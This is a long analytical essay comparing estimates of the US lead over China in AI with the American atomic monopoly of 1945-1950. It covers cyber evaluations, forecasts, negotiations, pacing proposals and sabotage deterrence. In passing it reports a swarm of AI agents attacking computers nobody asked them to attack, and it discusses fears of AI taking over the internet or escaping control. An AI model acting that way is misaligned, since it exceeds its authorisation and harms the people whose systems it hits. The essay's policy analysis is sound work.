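Within a week of the release, British and American government testers reached a very different result on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, describes two tests. The first gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The best American models managed to run any code they chose in 20 of the 41 cases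 on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The second asked models to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts and did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. The testers did not convert the gap into months. They warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability depended on a single benchmark, so it had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

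The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results, because a distilled model would learn little about subjects the original model refuses to discuss. This is plausible for Kimi K3, but it does not fit GLM-5.2, whose lag in cyber was shorter than its general lag.

By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Claude Fable 5.2, the leading American model, at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, at 47. The article cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and Epoch AI's finding of a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude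 Opus 5.5.

Its own figure of up to nine months is a projection based on the assumption that tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres, and better defences against distillation, will hurt Chinese developers. There were some signs of this, such as Zhipu reportedly postponing releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its method in the preceding weeks in ways that lowered Chinese scores a little, so the November gap is not comparable with the July one.

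The estimates went from a few weeks to as much as nine months in just over four months. The real lead may have changed much less. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, and if the leaders keep improving, it grows by about a month each month until the next release. A measurement on release day will therefore show a shorter lag than one made three months later, even if neither country has changed its pace. Articles about the lead tend to appear on release days, when the lag is shortest.

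### What officials and executives said about the lead

Most public estimates of the lead before 2025 were too high. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some experts put the United States at least three years ahead, according to Chow. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that China was once up to five years behind. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said Chinese companies were perhaps two years behind. A month later Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years and called that an eternity in his field.

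The widest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months. If Schmidt meant the ability of the best models, even his lower figure was at least ten months too long. He may also have meant chips and investment, where a lead of years was easier to defend. By December 2024 he had changed his mind, and said on American television that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to The Korea Times, it was the first Chinese model to upset world stock markets. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January alone. Investors were alarmed mainly by the low cost of training. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. If a company could train such a model so cheaply, American companies' enormous spending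 on chips might not protect their lead.

R1 had not erased that lead, but it surprised people who had expected a gap of years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model, and it arrived four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, and the first to do so was Llama 3 405B, from the American company Meta. On Epoch AI's index, R1 has 139.3 points and the full version of o1, released a month before R1, has about 142.7. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about three months of progress.

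Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded that month with a longer estimate, writing that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He was arguing for stronger export controls, but his estimate, unlike most public claims about the lead, was based on a specific comparison of models.

After R1, officials gave shorter estimates of the American lead. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put China three to six months behind. That November Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips to China, said it was "nanoseconds" behind. After Kimi K3's release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fedasiuk also told Chow that he didn't think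 anybody truly knew what was going on.

American forecasters had reacted similarly to Sputnik, revising their estimates of Soviet missiles too far. DeepSeek and Kimi K3 were real successes, but a single impressive release is weak evidence that a rival has closed the gap on other milestones.

Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans' fear of China no longer depends much on measurements of the American lead. She points out that evaluations showed Chinese models behind throughout the past year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up or about to win. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

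Qian argues that many people judge the race by China's resources instead, and often misread them:

- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
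- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and the large Chinese platforms keep outside companies from collecting theirs, so developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Her case is strongest for the next year or so, because a country can't quickly turn electricity into advanced chips. Over five or ten years, resources could matter more than the current lag. In the late 1940s, American analysts trusted a figure for Soviet uranium reserves that was far too low. Dismissing Chinese resources because they are not yet useful could be a similar mistake.

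### What developers, governments and the public can see

Every measurement of the lead so far compares models that outsiders can test. If each country's best model is still unreleased, the lead that matters to a government is the gap between those two models, and nobody is known to have tested both.

Counting an unreleased model can considerably change the estimated American lead. CAISI was able to test Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. On the benchmark of Chrome flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. An analyst limited to the public models would have put the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model at about 19 points, but it was 36 points with Mythos Preview included.

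A developer knows which models it is holding back and how good they are. It also knows how much of its research its models now do, which affects how fast it will improve. Outsiders learn this only if the company publishes a figure, and they usually have to trust the company's method. But an American developer lacks this inside knowledge of its Chinese competitors. It can test their released models, as anyone can, and it can see suspicious traffic on its service. Otherwise it relies on news reports, gossip and new employees.

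Gordin noticed that forecasters today, like those in the 1940s, face many competing organizations with private information, though companies rather than armies now keep most of the secrets. But Groves could then tell the president everything about the American side. No single person in AI could do that now, since OpenAI does not know what Anthropic has in its laboratory.

Government testers see more than the public does. CAISI and UK AISI ran American models with some safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about a model's abilities from a task it refuses. They need the companies' cooperation to do this. The American government can examine a Chinese open-weight model more freely than an American closed one, because it needs nobody's permission. It loses that advantage when Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba has done with its larger Qwen 4 model.

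A supervisory agency still depends on what AI companies choose to give it, so the concern in *La Nación* about outside evaluation is reasonable. But the newspaper overstates the problem in claiming that nobody outside the companies can evaluate their models. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described Chinese progress towards frontier models as one of the biggest unknowns in AI security and reported widespread confusion in the industry over how to measure AI risk.

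Political pressure can also limit what government testers publish. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had lost two heads within about three months. The White House had removed the first after four days, and the second resigned in July. He also cited reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models. Khanna is an opposition politician, and he was asking about press reports, not presenting findings of his own. But if the reports are right, CAISI's published figures may leave out some of what its testers know. His letter also repeats the view of "some experts" that China is only three to six months behind, although CAISI had published figures of eight months in May and about six in July.

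Three newer arrangements could give outsiders a better view of developers:

- **European law.** The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand technical documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and test the models itself if the documents are not enough. These powers took effect in August 2026. They cover Chinese companies too, so they could reveal how much computing power went into a Chinese model. But the Commission must protect trade secrets, and a model that a company uses only for its own internal work can fall outside the law.
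- **American state law.** A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. That gives officials some sight of unreleased models, but the companies write the summaries and the law does not require an independent audit.
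- **Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Such people could see unreleased models and watch how much research the models do. What the public learns will depend on what they are free to publish.

Only the European law applies to Chinese developers, and only to those that offer their models in Europe. The other two would clarify only the American side of the comparison.

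The information monopoly in AI is only partial, because officials can check claims about released models, though often not about unreleased ones. The Commerce Department had its own test results on Kimi K3 within a week, a kind of check that Truman had no way to make on a Soviet reactor.

### Whether insiders misjudge their rivals

Gordin found that people with more secret information tended to predict that the Soviets would take longer to build an atomic bomb. In forecasts of powerful AI, however, insiders often give shorter estimates than outsiders. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. La Nación reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, welcomed his audience to the age of artificial general intelligence when he introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

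AI researchers as a group gave much later dates than the insiders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060, so the group's estimate moved 13 years closer to the insiders' in one year. However, outperforming people at every task is a much stricter standard than what most developers mean by powerful AI or general intelligence.

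This does not contradict the nuclear pattern, because Groves was predicting a rival's progress and the developers are predicting their own. Groves was much better at predicting his own project's progress. On 30 December 1944 he wrote to the Army's chief of staff that the first uranium bomb should be ready about 1 August 1945, and the United States dropped it on 6 August. Within a year of that memorandum, he made the forecast about the Soviet bomb that was off by 16 years. He had schedules and production figures for Oak Ridge but nothing comparable for the Soviet Union.

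A forecast of a future lead depends on how fast each side will move. An insider who expects his own company to move fast and assumes that the rival will continue at its old pace will predict a longer lead. If he is too optimistic about his company and also underrates the rival, both errors make the predicted lead too long. Developers also have reasons to be optimistic that are unrelated to their access to inside information. They need investors, and people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join a company that builds it.

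There is little evidence on whether access biases estimates of a rival's *current* lag. In the cases above, those with better access tended to estimate longer lags. Amodei, who runs a frontier developer, put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind when the press thought it had nearly caught up. CAISI, using unpublished tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind when DeepSeek's own results suggested two. This resembles the pattern of the 1940s, but here the likelier explanation is that the private tests are better, since CAISI's results are about the Chinese models themselves, whereas Groves's secret knowledge was about American factories.

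There are only a few such cases, and the estimators' interests complicate them. An American developer would like the Chinese lag to be long if it wants investors to believe in its lead, but short if it wants lighter regulation. To separate bias from better information, someone would have to collect dated estimates for named milestones from people with different access to the facts, then wait to see who was right.

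A small test of this kind is already possible. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. If the eight-month lag that CAISI found in May still holds, a Chinese model should match GPT-5.5 on CAISI's combined measure around the end of December 2026. If one had matched it by late August, four months would have been the better estimate of the lag.

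## The argument that a lead buys time

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI usually think a lead would give it time to respond if AI became dangerous. A country that was ahead could slow down and make its systems safe, or propose an agreement to its rival while it still had something to offer. If the two countries were level, slowing down would risk defeat.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very fast, and he thought a country in a close race would find it extremely hard to keep them under control. He argued that a country with a lead of two years instead of two months could spend part of it on safety when the danger was greatest. Once the United States had clearly won, he wanted it to offer China a deal.

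Amodei made a similar case that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority, then share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 initiative to share civilian nuclear technology. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also produced much of the system that now limits that spread.

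In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and that they mainly need to avoid squandering their existing lead in computing power. According to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026), the aim is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would leave time to settle norms and hold talks on safety.

The argument has four premises:

1. The leader knows how far ahead it is.
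2. The lead lasts long enough to be of use.
3. The leader spends it on safety or on reaching an agreement.
4. Rivals accept this, or cannot prevent it.

If one of them fails, the lead may still bring profit or military power, but it does not buy time. The years from 1945 to 1950 mainly test the second use of that time, reaching an agreement, because nobody needed extra years to make an atomic bomb work as its owner intended.

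### What Washington knew about its own lead

Very few people in the American government knew how many bombs it had. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put the stockpile at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. The government later declassified more exact figures: 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The early bombs were stored as separate parts, and the historian David Alan Rosenberg found that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one.

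Truman received no formal count of the US atomic stockpile until 3 April 1947, almost two years into his presidency. The Atomic Energy Commission's written report left the numbers blank, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, told him the figures. Military planners had already drafted war plans against the Soviet Union without knowing the size of the stockpile.

This secrecy made it hard to judge what the lead was worth in a negotiation. In June 1946 the United States proposed swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, for any country that broke an agreement on atomic weapons. The United States had about nine bombs at the time, and it is doubtful whether these were enough to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union.

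A leader also has to notice when its rival catches up. For two years after Hiroshima, no American agency had the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests from a distance. Lewis Strauss, one of the atomic energy commissioners, pressed for a detection system in the spring of 1947, and in September Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the task to the Air Force. The Air Force tried out its methods on American tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 and had regular patrols by early 1949, only months before one of them picked up the Soviet test. If the Soviets had tested a bomb in 1947, Washington might have continued to believe for some time that it had a monopoly.

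### Approaches to Moscow, 1944 to 1945

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to use the lead to negotiate before anyone had a bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. In a memorandum that July he warned that a permanent threat to human security might outweigh any temporary advantage. He called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not say how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants. In September Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project secret and to look into Bohr's activities in case he was leaking information to the Russians.

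The memorandum that Bush and Conant sent Stimson the same month was more cautious. They wanted to begin sharing early by publishing the science, but to keep manufacturing and military details secret and have an international body carry out inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the two men thought other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came eleven months after those four years ended, which makes theirs one of the most accurate forecasts on record.

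Stimson changed his mind several times about what to ask of the Soviets in exchange for atomic information. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to share nothing without a real return, such as more freedom inside the Soviet Union. By June 1945 he thought the return could be international control or a settlement over Eastern Europe, but in July he again wanted Soviet liberalisation first. By September he had given up on such a trade and proposed a covenant under which the Soviets would not develop a bomb, while the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use their own bombs.

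In his memorandum to Truman of 11 September 1945, Stimson warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust. He wrote that whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build their own bomb mattered much less than whether they would be willing partners once they had it. His case for an early approach therefore did not depend on a forecast of when they would succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest a less flattering reason for his change of position, which is that he was about to retire and could leave a legacy at little risk to himself.

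James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but he became more cooperative when he found that it did not help him in negotiations. In November 1945 Bush gave him a plan in stages: open scientific exchange, then inspections and a gradual sharing of technical knowledge, and finally the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes took a looser version to Moscow in December, in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

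### From the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

Byrnes then set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and Lilienthal to prepare an American proposal. Its consultants, led by Oppenheimer, did most of the technical work, and the committee finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

The consultants started from the view that inspections alone would not be enough, because the same ore and many of the same plants can serve power stations and bombs. They therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every uranium mine and every plant with a military use. Countries could run harmless facilities under licence, with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. (This was not technically possible, though people believed it at the time.)

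The Authority would spread its dangerous plants among several countries. If the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have much of a head start. The United States would keep making bombs until the Authority existed. It would then hand over its bombs, material and plants in phases, giving up its whole lead in exchange for an arrangement in which no country had one.

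Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN commission. Baruch kept the outline of the report but changed some of its most important terms. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a different plan five days after Baruch's presentation.

| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
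| Uranium mines and refineries | International ownership | Private industry, under inspection | No international control |
| Early steps | Set up the Authority | Survey Soviet resources | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over in phases | Given up late in the process | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Plants spread out, so nobody gains much by seizing them | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own laws |
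| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | Abolished in atomic matters | Kept |

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan mattered most. The Soviets would have revealed their uranium resources at the start, while the United States would have given up little until much later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway through and lost little. The public dispute over the Security Council veto was less important, because the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the agreement would have been a threat of war, with or without a vote.

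Gromyko's terms were as one-sided as Baruch's, since the United States would have lost its bombs before it could verify that the Soviets weren't building any. Historians think Moscow proposed them for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. By mid-1946 American officials were also negotiating mainly for propaganda. In the December vote, ten countries supported the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

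The lead lasted long enough for a negotiation. The talks had failed by the end of 1946, and the monopoly lasted another 32 months. Diplomats had time for a second attempt, but few wanted one. By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement, their interests conflicted around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. If so, the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would probably have failed too, because Stalin was unlikely to let foreigners own Soviet mines. The historian David Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had followed Bohr's advice. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so this judgement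 is less secure for the Soviet side.

### Choices that rested on a long monopoly

Baruch's willingness to leave without a deal depended most clearly on a mistaken forecast. He and his associates preferred failure to further concessions because they thought failure would leave the United States dominant in atomic weapons for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe also trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly in early 1946 directly to Groves, who could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents did not know the secrets. In January 1946, Groves told Congress that if atomic weapons were to exist, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most".

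A correct forecast would have made failure look more damaging, but it might not have led to an offer Stalin could accept, because Truman had also decided by mid-1946 that concessions could not stop an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. Some officials were also relying on more than the monopoly. They believed the United States would stay ahead in the number of bombs and the means of delivering them even after a Soviet test, and they were right about the number of bombs for many years.

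Their confidence also rested on the weakness of the Soviet economy. But the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out to Zaidi and Dafoe that Soviet output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A programme of the same cost, spread over four years, would have taken less than 2% of output a year. The Soviet Union could therefore afford one, although shortages of uranium and skilled labour were real obstacles.

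The stockpile was small partly because many scientists had gone back to their universities after the war and the Hanford reactors were deteriorating. These problems mattered more than forecasts did. Forecasts better explain the late start on detection, since officials who expected no Soviet test before the 1950s had little reason to hurry, but in the confusion of demobilisation nobody had been made responsible for detection either.

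### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet test forced Washington to decide how to use what remained of its lead. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs, and its physicists had been considering a hydrogen bomb since the war. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

All the advisers present opposed such an effort. Most of them, including Conant, thought the United States should never build a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to ask other countries to pledge not to develop one. They argued that the United States could detect a foreign test, and that its existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if a country broke the pledge. This was an argument that a lead buys time. It was stronger than the one Baruch could have made in 1946, because the United States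 now had a large stockpile and its detection system had just been shown to work.

Truman rejected it on 31 January 1950. He met Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defense for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and heard that they could. He then announced that American work on the bomb would continue. The United States tested one in November 1952, one to three years before the Soviets.

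American restraint might not have slowed the Soviets. They were already working on fusion weapons, and Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped build theirs, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. Fermi and Rabi's proposal allowed for a Soviet refusal, which would have set the United States back some months. Truman made no offer that would have shown whether the Soviets would refuse.

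The United States would probably have considered the hydrogen bomb eventually even with an accurate forecast, because its physicists already had the idea. But the surprise of the Soviet test made the decision more urgent and strengthened the advocates of a crash programme. The mistaken forecasts therefore probably did harm first by making an agreement seem unnecessary, and later by making the Soviet success an emergency.

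### How much delay an AI lead can pay for

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies use some of the American lead in AI to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them. His reasons were that AI was helping to build its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. An extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, he wrote, could greatly reduce the risk.

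Amodei also argued that American companies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects would overtake them (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He thinks a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, because the Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding and could give China military dominance over democracies.

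If Chinese companies keep their pace, American companies with a lead of *L* months can gain at most *L* months of delay before the lead is gone, whether they slow down a little or stop altogether. When they drop to a fraction *s* of their previous pace, the lead shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month and lasts for *L* / (1 − *s*) months. At half speed, a lead of 6.5 months lasts for 13 months, but the American companies make 6.5 months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain a delay of 6.5 months.

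A lead of six or seven months is therefore too short to allow an extra year or two if China keeps up its pace. The calculation also depends on estimating *L* correctly, and recent estimates have ranged from a few weeks to nine months. A government that believed its lead was nine months when it was really four could slow down for five months too long. Bauschard adds that only some gaps in ability would change what a country's armed forces can do.

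However, Chinese companies might not keep their pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, partly because they benefit from distillation and leaked ideas. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow, so the lead would shrink more slowly than in the simple calculation. Even so, 13 to 14 months is near the bottom of Amodei's range.

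ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. The first is to limit computing power, or the use of AI to automate AI research. The United States would then lose much of its lead, but probably not all of it. The second is for companies to keep building models at the same speed but hold them back for testing before release. That would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. But it would do little about Amodei's first worry, because companies would still use the unreleased models to build the next ones.

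*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, and that this will matter more as AI systems do more of the research and other work. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and his colleagues estimated, a ninefold advantage should be worth about 25 months. The measured lag is about a quarter of that. Two things may each account for much of the difference: China is following the leader, and American computing power is divided among several companies that also use it to serve customers. Parrack also raises the possibility that China could pool its computing power while the United States could not.

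According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against smuggling and better security at AI companies, which he thinks could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The Decoder reported that an analysis Anthropic cited in May put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the danger Amodei described was 6 to 12 months away. If he is right about both periods, companies will have to slow down with roughly the lead they have now.

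Safety rules might also delay AI development much less than a general slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates propose would affect the race by only 1 or 2%, and notes that most advocates of a full pause want China to pause as well. Only large, one-sided slowdowns therefore depend on the argument for a long lead. By contrast, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, the leader cannot give up any of its lead.

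### Whether the leader would spend it

In 1946 the US government held the whole American lead in nuclear weapons, but private companies hold the American lead in AI, and they also compete with each other. A company that slows down alone loses ground first to its American competitors, however far behind China is.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and its new policy no longer commits it to a pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported. A company in a close contest can nearly always say that its lead is too small. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead without seeing its competitors' best models, which they keep private.

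The second step of Amodei's September plan is meant to solve this problem by having companies in democratic countries agree on limits. That would require an exemption from competition law, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI responded favourably, but Trump opposed a slowdown. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

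Amodei also admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company can do more to make others adopt good safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes other companies to pursue it too. He thinks the benefits of leading don't justify this, since a company can set an example on safety from second place, as Amodei also concedes.

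The leader's financial interests are another reason for doubt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leader with an interest in staying ahead could favour a slowdown that preserves its lead, or could keep finding reasons to delay one.

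Fear of China makes it easier to put off slowing down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used that fear to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down with safety laws. He has since moved towards legislation and now thinks the United States can slow down somewhat and stay in front. But anyone who still accepts the earlier argument can use it against slowing down, however large the lead. Baruch's negotiators did much the same when they treated their advantage as a reason to hold out for better terms.

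### Whether rivals could stop it

A rival that expects to lose badly may try to stop the leader from finishing. Schmidt's March 2025 warning about pre-emptive strikes came from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let another build a superintelligence that might escape control or give its builder permanent dominance. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

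The threatened country could begin by spying on the project and secretly damaging its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centre or its power supply, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. The paper argued that this threat already existed and could keep the peace if governments made it predictable, for example by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building large data centres far from cities. If that is right, the fourth premise fails for any attempt at a monopoly, because a rival would not tolerate a decisive lead, though it might tolerate one of a few months.

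That same month, RAND Corporation researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr challenged the comparison with mutual assured destruction in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. The two kinds of deterrence do work very differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. A saboteur would have to act beforehand, without knowing how close the project was to success, and the sabotage would have to work. A project that had spread its training across several sites, or kept copies of its weights elsewhere, could start again.

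The history of nuclear weapons includes some sabotage but few open attacks. The Allies sabotaged Germany's heavy water during a war they were already fighting, and the plan to contaminate the Bitterfeld calcium came to nothing. The United States never bombed Soviet nuclear plants during its monopoly, although some Americans called for a preventive war. In 1963 and 1964 it considered attacking China's plants but decided against it. These cases suggest that a government will often tolerate a weapon it fears rather than go to war. An attack on an AI project in the United States or China would be riskier than any of these, because both countries now have nuclear weapons.

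A wide lead can still be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself, because Amodei fears that AI systems could escape human control but treats them as obedient tools of the leading country when he writes about China. A defender of the lead can answer that the extra time is meant for making AI systems obedient.

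### When rivals agree

China has shown little sign of accepting a slowdown on American terms. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The newspaper would probably have attacked any American proposal, but it had a point about this one, because it asks China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the two countries has already held back an international safety framework.

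The New Indian Express describes a model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two countries choose whether to race or pause based on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and the likelihood that the advantage exists. The model has four outcomes: both pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. Amodei wants to prevent the last outcome with export controls.

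In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see losing control as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. This result follows from the researchers' assumptions and isn't evidence of what Beijing would do. But it does identify something a lead cannot supply by itself, a reason for the follower to want restraint. The Soviets had no such reason in 1946, because an agreement on American terms would have left them without a bomb and given them little in return.

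Agreements on nuclear weapons came later, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy cities in the other. Both countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, fourteen years after the monopoly ended and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The two superpowers first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963, so it did not have to lose its whole lead before the two could reach an agreement.

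Other things had changed besides vulnerability. Stalin was dead, and satellites and other instruments could check compliance without inspectors on the ground. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but permitted underground tests, which were much harder to detect. The 1972 limits applied to missile launchers, which satellites could count. By contrast, nobody can yet measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving itself.

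Amodei recognises this difficulty. According to Kumari, he thinks an agreement with China would need either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. He would start with bans on particular dangerous uses, then add tests for acute risks and perhaps a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He thinks a broad limit on AI progress would be much harder to achieve because the temptation to cheat would be enormous.

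If governments agree mainly because they share a danger, a wider American lead could delay an agreement with China by making the American government feel safe while the Chinese government felt cornered. But the shared danger could be losing control of their own AI systems rather than the other country's weapons, and a Chinese government that feared this would have a reason to accept limits even while it was behind. The United States doesn't need a lead to find out whether the Chinese government has this fear. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to prepare for international coordination on automated AI research, and IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing talks with China to work out guidelines and ways of verifying them now.

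## Objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons

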